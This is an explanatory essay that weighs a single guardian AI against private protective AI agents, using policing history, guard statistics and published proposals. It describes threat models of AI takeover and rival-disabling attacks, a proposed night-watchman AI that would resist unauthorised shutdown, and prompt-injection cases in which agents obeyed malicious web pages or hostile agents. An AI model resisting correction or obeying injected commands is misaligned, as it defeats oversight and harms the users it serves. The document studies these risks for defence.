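# A guardian AI and private protective agents: should safety come from one system or from layers?

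## Public protection, private protection and AI

A guardian AI is a single AI system, or a jointly run group of systems, whose task is to protect everyone in a territory or the whole world. A private protective agent is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as answering calls or moving money) that a person or organisation obtains to protect their own interests. Both respond to the worry that AI will make fraud, intrusion, manipulation and attack cheap enough to reach nearly everyone. They differ in who gets protection, who pays for it and who gives the orders. Societies have argued over the same points about police and hired guards for about two centuries.

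Suppose an elderly man lives in a country whose phone and payment networks run a public fraud filter. The filter keeps a list of phone numbers and bank accounts that fraudsters have already used, and blocks any call or transfer involving them. Every household gets the filter, and his also pays for an AI agent that answers calls from unfamiliar numbers and checks large payments. One afternoon, a caller using a clone of his daughter's voice rings from a number nobody has reported and asks for £4,000. The public filter lets the call through. The agent rings the daughter's phone, gets no answer, and holds the transfer until she confirms it.

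The man is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and his household has layered protection. The filter gives him baseline protection, which everyone receives whether or not they pay, and the agent gives him supplementary protection. If there were no agent and the filter were enlarged until it could judge a cloned voice for every household in the country, the arrangement would become a guardian AI. One version, the night-watchman AI, would only keep the peace. Without the filter, the arrangement would be protection by private protectors only, in which each household has whatever agent it can afford, or none.

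These arrangements overlap. A guardian AI that dealt only with large attacks would serve as a baseline and leave plenty for private agents to do. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about how much the public system should cover and whether people may add to it.

### Public goods, club goods and externalities

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting is the textbook case. Each household gets the light whether or not it contributes, so voluntary payments bring in too little, which is the usual argument for taxes. A club good also serves many people at once, but its provider can exclude those who do not pay or belong. Examples include a patrol inside a gated estate and a bank's screening of its own customers' payments.

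Police work is only partly a public good. A police force that deters burglars protects a whole town, but an officer taking a statement at one address can't attend a call elsewhere. *Policing in partnership* (2025), from the British think tank the Police Foundation, points out that demand for policing has always outstripped supply, and forces have always rationed it.

The fraud filter has the opposite mixture. Covering one more household costs almost nothing, so there is little need to ration it. But its operator could easily disconnect any household, whereas no one can cut a single household off from street lighting. The filter is public because somebody decided it should be. The same software sold by subscription would be a club good.

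An externality is an effect on people who took no part in a purchase. If the fraudster gives up on the man with the agent and rings his neighbour, the agent has caused displacement, the shift of crime from protected targets to less protected ones. If the agent reports the new number to the public filter, everyone else gets a spillover benefit, a reduction in risk that they did not pay for. If the agent hangs up on a hospital calling from an unfamiliar line, the hospital is worse off. The man who buys the agent has little reason to weigh any of these effects, so a market in protection can supply too much protection that displaces crime and too little that stops it.

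### Policing, private security and private police

Shearing (1992), in *The Relation between Public and Private Policing*, defined policing as preserving the peace, meaning activity intended to assure people that they can go about their business without interference to themselves or their property. Criminologists have mostly dropped the everyday definition of policing as what the police do. On Shearing's definition, a society can have several guarantors of peace at once, including the state. His examples of security already included computer codes that nobody breaks.

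Jones and Newburn proposed a tighter definition in 1998, which *What is the Privatisation of Policing?* (White, 2020) quotes as an example of the scholarly norm. It covers organised order maintenance, enforcement, investigation and crime prevention, but only where the people involved, or others, see such work as a central part of their purpose. The difference matters for AI because a general assistant that both books train tickets and screens calls is policing in Shearing's sense, but probably not in Jones and Newburn's. *Managing the Boundary Between Public and Private Policing* (Sparrow, 2014) counts comparable human workers among the providers of private policing, such as shop clerks who watch for shoplifters and flight crews who watch passengers.

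Private security is the narrower business of guards, patrols and protective services that particular clients pay for, whether or not the guards have police powers. Private police are privately funded officers who have some police powers, such as arrest. Most guards are not private police, and US constitutional law treats guards as ordinary citizens unless the state deputises them. Older writing uses "private police" much more loosely, often as an insult. Shearing recounts how US congressional committees applied the phrase to the forces of railroad and mining companies, as a deliberate contradiction in terms.

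### How private provision grew

Before 1829, England had almost only private protectors. The Police Foundation describes unpaid village constables with little training, and the "hue and cry", which could call out a community to catch a suspect. According to Shearing, only the wealthy could afford the Bow Street Runners, a fee-for-service force in London, and one notorious thief-taker grew rich on fees for returning goods from crimes he was responsible for. Robert Peel's Metropolitan Police replaced much of this in 1829. Public forces then spread around the world, and historians came to believe that a strong enough state would make hired protection unnecessary.

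Private security grew again across much of the West from the 1970s. White names the fiscal crisis of that decade as a key factor. Governments held down police budgets while crime was rising, and private firms met part of the remaining demand. The pattern returned after the 2008 financial crisis, when the British government cut the Home Office police budget by 20 per cent between 2010 and 2015. But tight budgets cannot be the whole explanation, at least in the United States, where by Sparrow's account the industry was already growing rapidly in the late 1960s. White also lists a rising sensitivity to risk and the spread of mass private property, large privately owned places that the public uses, such as shopping malls.

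The internet then moved a great deal of crime online, where police were weakest. The Police Foundation reports that fraud affects about four million people a year in England and Wales. Forces short of officers gave priority to violent and sexual offences, so banks and telephone companies became the "first line of defence" against fraud more or less by default.

Some of the British experiments resemble the household with its agent. Residents of Frinton, in Essex, added a second protector by buying patrols from a private security company. Residents of Hampstead, in London, sought more of the public protection they already had by trying to crowdfund additional police officers. A person who wants AI to provide more than baseline protection could likewise buy a separate agent or, if the operator allowed it, a higher grade of the public system.

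### Counting guards and police

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 1,283,470 security guards and 670,520 police and sheriff's patrol officers in the United States in May 2025, or 1.9 guards for each officer. Including first-line supervisors on both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.65. Guard, investigation and armoured-car firms employ 59 per cent of the guards, according to the Bureau's *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*. The rest work for schools, hospitals, shops and other employers, some of them public.

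The Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards in the United Kingdom, had 454,961 licence holders on 1 April 2026 (SIA, 2026). The Police Foundation's figure of 169,500 police officers for the whole country gives about 2.7 licence holders per officer. The Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026) gives 145,886 full-time-equivalent officers on 31 March, but using that figure would exaggerate the ratio because it leaves out Scotland and Northern Ireland. Some licence holders may also work few hours as guards, or none. About 71 per cent of licences in February 2026 were for door work, according to the trade magazine Professional Security, but a door licence also allows its holder to work as a contract guard.

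The British trend does not fit easily with the view that guards simply fill gaps left by the police. *2A Headcount* (2026), an official series, shows that the number of licence holders rose 28 per cent, from 360,116 in January 2020 to 460,138 in January 2026. Police numbers in England and Wales also rose for most of that period, peaking in March 2024.

South Africa has gone furthest of the three. Mabena's *Private security 'opens door to crime'* (2026) reports 637,675 active private security officers and 17,146 firms. The number of officers is plausible, given that a committee paper published by the Parliamentary Monitoring Group counts 577,444 in March 2023. The police service had 187,681 staff in 2024/25, according to Daily Friend's *SAPS tightens finances but struggles with forensics violence* (2025). The Institute for Security Studies' *Is South Africa's Police-to-Population Ratio Falling?*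 (2026) estimates that about 17 per cent of police personnel do administrative or other support work, which would leave about 156,000 officers, or one for every four guards. The Institute also cautions that other public agencies do police work, so the real ratio of guards to police is probably lower. Guards there are close to being an auxiliary force, and eNCA's *Private security to bolster police on 30 June* (2026) described a plan to deploy half a million of them alongside the police.

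Comparisons over time are less reliable than these snapshots. For the United States in the 1990s, the Police Foundation cites a ratio of about three security workers to one police officer, while Sparrow gives only 1.5 to one. The two figures presumably cover different sets of workers. The number of American guards has grown from roughly 1 million in 2010 to nearly 1.3 million, but comparing the higher 1990s ratio with the current 1.9 would suggest a thirty-year decline. Sparrow also cites a 2013 study that found slightly fewer private security workers than police across Europe, 31 against 36 per 10,000 inhabitants. So the claim that guards outnumber police almost everywhere in the developed world needs some care, even if the trend is clear.

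### What guards can and cannot teach about AI

Nobody has yet run a guardian AI, so nobody can measure how one performs. But public police and paid guards have worked in the same cities for decades. When a neighbourhood or a university buys extra protection, criminologists have been able to study whether crime falls, whether it moves to nearby areas, and who is held responsible when a guard hurts someone. The same questions arise for AI agents. Sparrow sorts the debate over private policing into five kinds of benefit and seven kinds of risk, and lists the effect on equality under both.

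Most of this evidence comes from layered arrangements, in which private guards work under a state that keeps a near-monopoly on lawful force. It is therefore strongest on the effects of adding private protection to a public baseline. The nearest cases of purely private protection are old and poorly measured. There are hardly any cases of a single guardian, since even the most state-centred systems left some protection in private hands, and White treats the full state monopoly as an ideal type to measure real arrangements against.

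Four differences between guards and AI agents limit the comparison further.

Copying an AI agent is cheap because each copy starts with the same skills as the original and requires paying only for the computing time it uses. Hiring another security guard means paying another wage, at the median $38,370 a year in the United States in 2024, for someone who works shifts of about eight hours. Copying agents might therefore ease the shortage that forces police to ration their time, except that attackers can copy their agents too.

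Many agents share one underlying model, the trained program that does their reasoning. Households could buy agents under a dozen brand names that all depend on the same model, so a message that deceives one agent deceives most of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several safeguards fail at once. Two human guards from the same company, by contrast, have different habits, so a story that fools one may not fool the other.

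AI agents act faster than people can review their actions. When a human guard sees a break-in, the guard phones the police and writes a report, which gives a supervisor some chance to step in. One agent can freeze an account and another can retaliate before anyone has read the first alert. People can then control the agents only by setting limits beforehand or holding an inquiry afterwards.

A guard's powers come largely from law, including the property rights of whoever hired the guard, while an agent's powers depend in practice on which accounts, devices and networks it can reach. Without access to the old man's bank account, his agent could not have held the £4,000, even with legal authority to do so. The same access would also have let it send the money somewhere else illegally. A bank or phone company can widen or cancel such powers by changing a permission, without asking a legislature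 or a court.

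## A single guardian AI

Eric Neyman, who researches AI alignment (getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend), published a detailed design for a guardian AI in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI much more capable than humans. Neyman's ASI would have the narrow job of keeping the peace between countries. Its name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous.

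Neyman wrote the proposal for a situation in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, AI goes from assisting people to far surpassing them within a year or two, and researchers have more or less solved alignment. He thinks that world would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only a few governments had it, one that was falling behind might start a nuclear war to stop an enemy from gaining a permanent advantage.

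### How the night watchman would work

A leading country or a coalition would build the system, perhaps as the main part of a treaty between the United States and China. To make the system verifiable, the major powers would first agree on a written list of duties, similar to the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Each power would then get enough access to the training process to check that the AI had learned those duties and that nobody had hidden a backdoor in it. Neyman isn't sure this is achievable, and would settle for the powers mostly trusting the process.

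The night watchman would look for large threats such as invasions, genocide and bioterrorism. A small laboratory is harder to detect than an army massing on a border, but Neyman guesses that a superintelligence would not need very intrusive surveillance to find one. He leaves smaller-scale crimes, including one-off murders, to national governments. Even this guardian would therefore be only one layer of protection, and it would not stop a caller from cloning a daughter's voice to deceive her elderly father.

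Suppose the night watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland. It tells Russia that it has noticed and that the invasion will fail. A rational government would then back down. If Russia goes ahead, the night watchman destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. The warning works only if the night watchman is overwhelmingly stronger than the country it warns. Against a nuclear power, it would have to be able to stop every missile. Neyman also sketches a weaker version that relies on diplomacy, in case governments refuse to hand over that much force.

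Other superintelligences are the biggest threat to the arrangement. The night watchman would either block training runs that might produce them or audit the new systems closely enough to be sure they wouldn't do anything it would want to stop. Countries will want powerful AI for other purposes, so the night watchman would also keep improving itself to raise the level of capability it can safely allow everyone else. Neyman would let it earn money in the world economy to pay for this.

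Neyman suggests that a panel of people, AIs, or people with AI advisers settle unclear cases, much as courts interpret statutes. The night watchman could also simulate the agreement that a chosen panel would reach, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. Changing its duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers, and it would resist any other attempt to alter it or shut it down.

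Besides preventing wars, the proposed night watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, using AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and using extortion in negotiations. One commenter on the post called these added duties poison pills, because most negotiation involves some kind of leverage, and doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Another pointed out that the possibility of war shapes what countries accept in negotiations. If a guardian bans war, its founders have to decide what happens when talks fail. On Earth they might rely on existing property rights, but space has none, so they might have to settle questions that Neyman hoped to leave to a wiser generation.

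### Earlier guardians

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more sweeping guardian in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His "Sysop" would be a kind of operating system for the Solar System. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they controlled, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail with the equivalent of an error message. The Sysop would also stop anyone from creating an AI that could suffer and then tormenting it on a home computer, so unlike the night watchman, it would reach into private life.

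Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the general term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that hardly anybody noticed in daily life. The night watchman could prevent threats to its supremacy, but it would control the major features of its domain only in part, since it would police borders but leave taxes to states.

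Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted a guardian with less intelligence and many more powers. His AI Nanny would be roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, and it would work to abolish disease and scarcity while holding back technologies that threatened its mission. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, and he came to the idea reluctantly. He supported it because he thought technology was letting people do more and more damage with less money and skill, while governments were growing less able to keep track of it.

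*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises several versions of a guardian AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A "Gatekeeper" prevents the creation of a second superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can, but technological progress stalls for ever. A "Protector God" helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists, and a "Benevolent Dictator" runs society openly. In the "1984" scenario, a human surveillance state permanently prevents anyone from building a superintelligence. The night watchman is closest to the Gatekeeper, but the night watchman is supposed to keep progress going by improving itself.

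### The case for one guardian

Yudkowsky's main argument was that separate superintelligences would leave gaps in protection. If each new one founded its own community with its own rules, most of them might be good, but he compared the process to turning over cards, where the ace of spades comes up sooner or later. If one new AI in a hundred were a dangerous aggressor, the chance of getting at least one would be 63 per cent after a hundred AIs and over 99 per cent after five hundred. The aggressor would then take over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Perfect defences would create a different problem, because the ruler of a sealed community could torture its inhabitants and nobody outside could reach them. Yudkowsky concluded that a single system underneath all the communities would probably be better, though he treated this as a prediction that evidence could overturn.

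A single guardian would also have no other guardians to race against. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that may be unsolvable without a singleton, and notes that they are costly even when no war follows. If each country had its own guardian, each guardian would have to keep up with the strongest of the others, and none could easily tell a rival's defensive improvements from preparations for an attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several powerful AIs stands to lose nothing by seizing power, it could pull the rest into a conflict that most of them would prefer to avoid. The paper draws an analogy with arms races between states but does not prove the conjecture.

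A single guardian could also protect everyone equally. If it stops an engineered pandemic, it also protects people who could never afford an agent of their own. But a treaty can make that protection unequal. Neyman accepts that the founders might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign, which he would find sad but perhaps necessary. The guardian would then protect the people of Taiwan from other threats but not from the attack they have most reason to fear. His idea of resolving ambiguities in proportion to national power would also tend to favor powerful countries.

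### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked how many dominant AIs to expect, which they call the polarity problem. Their draft paper assumes that at least one AI is strategic and seeks power, and that the first such AI would like to disable any rival before the rival can interfere with its plans. Their model has three parameters:

- attack time, how long the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack
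- defence time, how long the second AI needs to prepare a defence
- lag time, how far the second AI is behind the first

A single AI ends up dominant if attack time is less than defence time plus lag time. Suppose an attack takes ten days to prepare, a defence takes six, and the second AI is five days behind. The defence will be ready on day eleven, a day too late, even though it takes less time to prepare than the attack. In the simplest version of the model, the time an AI takes to mature doesn't matter, because it is the same for both sides and cancels out.

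The real values are unknown, so the paper shows how to work with probabilities. In one example, someone expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. They give 92 per cent probability to the orderings in which the leader must win, so they should give at least 92 per cent to a single dominant AI. In a second example, all three times are normally distributed, with means of 15 for the lag, 30 for attack and 3 for defence. The probability of a single winner is then about 0.3 per cent. With means of 60 for the lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, it is almost 100 per cent. These illustrative numbers show that the answer depends heavily on the length of the lag.

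A capable AI might also hold back from an attack it would probably win. In the fuller version of the model, the leader attacks only if the expected value of attacking is greater than the value of leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It will attack if it sees more than about a 17 per cent chance of success. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to minus 100, it needs a chance above 75 per cent. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, since an AI that attacks when it is actually behind may be destroyed before it finishes preparing. Having more rivals discourages them too, because an attacker has to divide its resources and beat every rival in time. The model therefore predicts a single dominant AI when leads are long and attacks are quick, and several AIs when many are evenly matched and unsure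 who is ahead.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer than one. If each AI had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner would leave humanity with a 10 per cent chance of a friendly superintelligence. A large population would almost certainly include some friendly ones, and people might survive as junior partners in a coalition with them. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same arithmetic in his deck of cards argument but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he asks whether one bad AI will turn up rather than whether enough good ones will. Whether the bad AI or the good ones matter more depends on whether a few defenders can hold off an aggressor, and on how often the AIs fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity could die as a bystander in a long war between AIs.

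Their 10 per cent argument also assumes that each AI's chance of being unfriendly is independent of the others'. If all the AIs came from similar training methods, one flaw could make every one of them unfriendly, which is the common-mode failure again. They note that a more varied population might, however, be harder to align, because no single technique would work on all of it. They are also wary of simply encouraging more projects, since that would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AI at all. They have more confidence in making a failed attack worse for the attacker.

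The model applies only loosely to a guardian that governments build by agreement, because it assumes that AIs won't bargain, that one successful attack disables a rival permanently and that one completed defence works for good. But it does suggest how secure an established guardian would be. An AI that is behind can win only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. A guardian that is years ahead and defends itself within days would therefore be almost impossible to remove, which is reassuring if the guardian is good.

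### If the guardian is wrong or captured

Bostrom made the standard objection himself: "All the eggs are in one basket." When a state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to a better-run country. None of these would help against a bad singleton, which might also last forever.

Training could give a guardian AI the wrong goals. Neyman assumes that alignment is basically solved, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that today's training methods do not produce AIs that people could safely trust with the capacity to take over. It adds that nobody can give an AI a particular goal by adjusting its weights, the numbers that training produces, or predict with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Chinese inspectors trying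 to verify the night watchman could therefore read its list of duties, watch the whole training run and still not know what it would do in its first real crisis. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that a night watchman would probably pick up many values besides peacekeeping, so governments could not count on its neutrality. Goertzel wanted his AI Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it was misreading its goals, but he admitted that it might misread that instruction too.

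Goertzel and Yudkowsky both argued that power would not necessarily corrupt the guardian, because abuse of power comes from human psychology, which an AI need not share. That may be true, but the people who control the AI could still abuse its power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the danger of "snap coups", in which whoever commands a superintelligence overrides every existing political and military authority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues against Leopold Aschenbrenner's hope for an American lead, because an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, and China might go to war before the monopoly was complete. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for a rival's fear that the leading state will use its AI to end the rival's existence as a country. A guardian that one country built alone could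 therefore provoke the war it was supposed to prevent, which is why Neyman puts so much effort into verification.

One commenter suggested that an AI inspector could search very widely for bioweapons and then have its memory wiped of everything except its report on them, which is impossible with a human inspector. Another replied that people would have no reason to believe this promise, and that governments would be tempted to use the access for other purposes. Wiping the memory addresses leaks, but it doesn't stop someone from changing what the inspector looks for.

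The founders' terms could also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Neyman says a night watchman whose rules named the United States and China would be like an old treaty that still gave the Vatican great power today, so he would keep countries' names out of the watchman's amendment rules. But a consensus rule gives every major power a veto, even over changes to a bad founding bargain, and a looser rule would make the system easier to capture. More broadly, he argues that the night watchman wouldn't lock much in because its role is so limited. One commenter rejected this outright, saying that giving a machine so much power would be a form of mass disempowerment however lightly the machine used it.

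Another commenter asked, "But who night-watches the night-watchman?" Neyman's post already contained some possible answers. Different AIs could handle biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Or one system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within bounds and a third could carry it out, like branches of government. This would catch some errors, but fewer if all three ran on the same underlying model.

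If the United States and China can't trust a shared system, Neyman suggests that a Chinese night watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everyone else. Neither country would then judge itself. But if China moved against Taiwan, the American system would try to stop it, and the Chinese system might try to stop the American one. Neyman leaves this problem open and says it resembles that of interpreting a single guardian's duties. Mediating between two armed guardians seems worse than interpreting the rules of one, since a single guardian can at least wait for a ruling. A commenter preferred completely separate territories, with people free to move to the guardian they liked best. That would bring back some of the emigration and competition that Bostrom said a singleton lacks, along with the gaps that Yudkowsky wanted to close.

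The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its forecasters recommend, delays the guardian until people have better reason to trust it. Under the plan described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would first trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips and then audit each other's data centres. The forecasters calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both countries would spend that time on alignment. Around 2040, they would give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments kept control of ordinary policy. A president could still run the country but could not launch missiles during a coup. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how each side would watch the other and could destroy its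 computing power, but contains no real procedures for making decisions together. Neyman's proposal for American and Chinese night watchmen also lacks such procedures.

### The argument for concentrated control

Most defenders of a guardian treat concentrated power as a drawback that they have to limit. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), argues that it might be the least bad option even if the AI obeyed one person. He thinks the world would be unstable if many people had AIs that could invent weapons and build better AIs, because defences would have to work against every new kind of attack. Preventing those attacks would take constant, detailed surveillance of computing and manufacturing, and whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that spreading AI around was supposed to avoid.

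Herd expects a ruler with a loyal superintelligence to become kinder over time. He believes that most people care at least a little about others, and that past rulers did much of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. A ruler with this AI would have no rivals to fear and nothing to gain from exploiting anyone, and could get honest advice by asking for it. Herd puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10 per cent, with large uncertainty, and would prefer to slow AI development if that were possible.

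One reader called this wishful thinking and argued that people who hurt others for a small profit are not good people with bad incentives. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter when a superintelligence could produce everything. But abundance might not remove other motives, such as status, revenge and ideology. No historical ruler has had the security Herd describes, so his percentages depend on a view of human psychology that nobody can test in advance. Even his own figures include a 10 per cent chance of a permanent and very bad outcome, which is an enormous risk.

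The surveillance argument does not depend on any of this and is harder to dismiss. In an earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd conceded that humanity might survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under different governments. He now mentions that encryption might let many parties run the surveillance together, using publicly checkable AIs that answer questions about security threats and keep everything else private. Nobody has worked out such a system in detail. If it were possible, stopping the most dangerous attacks would not require giving a single guardian everyone's secrets.

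## Private protective agents

A private protective agent works on a much smaller scale than a guardian AI. It monitors one person's phone, inbox and bank account, so it can stop the everyday frauds that a night-watchman guardian AI would leave to national governments. It can also use private knowledge that few people would want a public system to hold, such as that a man's daughter never rings him during working hours.

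### From a message to a decision

When a message arrives, the agent works out who claims to have sent it and what the sender wants. It compares the message with known frauds and looks for anything out of character, such as an urgent plea from a relative who has never asked for money. It lets harmless messages through and refuses obvious frauds. For the rest, it needs to check the story through a channel the sender doesn't control, which is why the old man's agent rang his daughter's own phone. In the meantime it can negotiate, perhaps by asking the bank for a day's delay. If it still can't decide, it asks the man himself, a relative, the bank or the police for help.

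Checking the stopped messages matters because most messages are honest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are frauds, and the agent's first screening misses 10 per cent of the frauds and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the honest messages. It will stop 9 frauds and about 50 honest messages. If the agent deleted everything it stopped, it would protect the man from most of the frauds, but he would also lose honest messages, which could include some from his doctor.

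### Guardian Angels

The most ambitious design is an AI that imitates the person it protects. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes giving each person a language model that learns their values and preferences and then acts as they would. Branwen traces part of the idea to learning on a phone call that his great-aunt's voicemail was always full. Phone scams were so common that she no longer trusted herself to handle calls, and her daughter screened everything. He asked himself why he would do any better in a few years, when the scams would be much more sophisticated.

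Most chatbots today run on frozen weights, so the model doesn't change while people use it. A user's corrections stay in the text the model is currently reading, or in a short file of notes. Branwen thinks this is a poor basis for protection, because an attack that works once can work again the next day. His guardian angel would keep training instead. Each time it read a new email or a new answer from its principal, it would try to predict the text, then adjust its weights slightly to predict it better. Researchers call this dynamic evaluation, a standard technique for language models in the 2010s.

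A known problem with continual training is that a model can lose old skills as it learns new facts. To prevent this, Branwen would mix in a little old training data, at an extra cost of perhaps 5 per cent, and use a large model with spare capacity. He would also have the model paraphrase and annotate what it reads before training on it. Otherwise it tends to memorise a fact in one wording and fail to recall it when a question is worded differently.

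The angel would ask its principal whenever it was unsure. To estimate its uncertainty, it could consist of several models trained on the same person and treat disagreement among them as a reason to ask. It would then train on the answer so that it didn't have to ask the same question again. Well-chosen questions can be very efficient. For example, if the old man has a consistent limit, somewhere up to £1,024, on the payments he would approve without a second thought, ten questions that each halve the remaining range will find it to within a pound. Learning it from his ordinary spending might take hundreds of payments. Real people are less consistent than this. Branwen expects many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day, and he would distrust an angel that never asked.

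Branwen's security argument concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads. A general chatbot serves anyone who types to it, so it has little way to tell its user's orders from a stranger's. An attacker can make it misuse the access its user gave it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. An angel trained to be one man would have no more reason than he would to obey an email demanding his passwords. Branwen presents this as speculation and has no test results for it.

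The idea seems reasonable for instructions that make no sense for the principal, but the caller with the cloned voice isn't asking for anything strange. The old man would send £4,000 to a daughter in trouble, and an agent that copied him perfectly would send it too. Branwen wants the angel to imitate its principal "but with higher quality", which would help if the man's mistakes came from haste or tiredness. If they came from a trusting nature, the agent would have to learn his kindness without his credulity, and Branwen doesn't explain how training would separate the two.

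Continual training is also expensive. Calculating the weight updates takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction, so the total is at least three times the usual computation, and more if several models run together. Branwen thinks that designers in mid-2026 should aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month, sell it to people like chief executives and researchers, and release cheaper versions later. Most households would have to wait or accept a weaker agent.

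He has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea, so he has a commercial interest in it. His first prototype is a model of himself with fewer than 100 billion parameters, trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. He plans to test whether it can predict comments he wrote recently and turn a single sentence into an essay he would publish unchanged. Both tests measure how well the model imitates him, but finding out whether it resists manipulation would require someone to attack it.

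### Lighter and more local designs

*Design Sketches* (2026), a set of rough proposals from the research organisation Forethought, includes a guardian angel that mostly gives advice. It is one of five tools called "angels-on-the-shoulder", alongside better recommendation feeds, tutors, briefings for decisions and a coach for personal reflection. The angel would work across a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, looking for signs of financial, legal, privacy and personal trouble, and for signs that the user was tired or rushed. Depending on how serious the problem was, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give a full warning. With the user's consent, it could also alert someone they trusted.

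This angel leaves the decision with its user, so its mistakes do less damage. But a frightened father has to read and believe the warning while the caller is begging him to hurry. Forethought also expects people to switch off such a system unless it is very reliable, because frequent false warnings are annoying. One of the first products Forethought suggests is a modest plugin that catches angry emails before they are sent.

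Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for AI that runs on people's own devices and is "explicitly loyal to them" in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AIs wipe out humanity by 2030. He imagined a person using a slightly weaker AI to defend against a superhuman persuader. An early example of such a tool is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone. Getting everyone to adopt these tools would take a long time, so he would settle at first for protecting politicians, civil servants and the programmers who make the most important decisions.

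Buterin would rather protect potential victims than hunt down every attacker, and compares this to giving sheep armour instead of hunting wolves. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agrees that armour is better where it works. But he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because people can't wear body armour all the time, and he would choose between the two approaches case by case. Armour seems more practical against fraud than against murder, since an agent can check a payment without inconveniencing its owner much.

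By the following spring, Buterin was running a version of this himself. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes a laptop running Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. The model works in a sandbox, a closed area of the computer where it can see only the files he chooses. Through a small separate program, it can read his email and messages and write to Buterin himself without his approval, but it needs his approval to write to anyone else. For an Ethereum wallet, he suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day and requiring human approval above that.

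In one test, Buterin asked the local model to send what looked like a scam email. It refused the first time, and the second time it warned him to reconsider. But it calculated the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when the right answer is 2,768. For some difficult cryptographic programming, he gave up on the local model and used Claude, which got it right at the first attempt. He concludes that local AI is already good enough for transcription, summaries and translation but far too weak for much of his work. An attacker can use the strongest model available, so a local protective agent may be outmatched.

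Branwen thinks local models are a dangerous temptation, because a machine at home is exposed to burglars, nosy relatives and unreliable internet connections, and hardly anybody wants to maintain a server. He would put each angel on a tamper-resistant machine in a data centre, encrypt the connection, and let the principal's device check which software the machine is running. Buterin would use similar hardware for tasks his laptop can't handle, but he warns that researchers regularly find ways to break its security. The choice is partly between a weaker local model that few companies can interfere with and a stronger remote one that depends on a chip maker and a hosting company.

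### When the agent is the way in

A protective agent reads messages from strangers and has access to valuable things, which makes it an attractive target. Buterin cites a demonstration in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to summarise web pages. One malicious page contained instructions to download and run a program, and the agent followed them. He also cites a finding that about 15 per cent of the add-on "skills" researchers examined for such agents contained malicious instructions.

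One answer is to have another agent watch the first. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested this in five simulated settings, including a travel service, a personal assistant and a small software company. In each setting, several AI agents shared the work, and one of them was secretly hostile. It tried to persuade the others to take one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files or buying something without permission. Each agent took a turn as the hostile one, and an attack counted as successful if any of them succeeded. The success rate ranged from 40 per cent for the Qwen3 model to 82 per cent for the larger of two Llama models.

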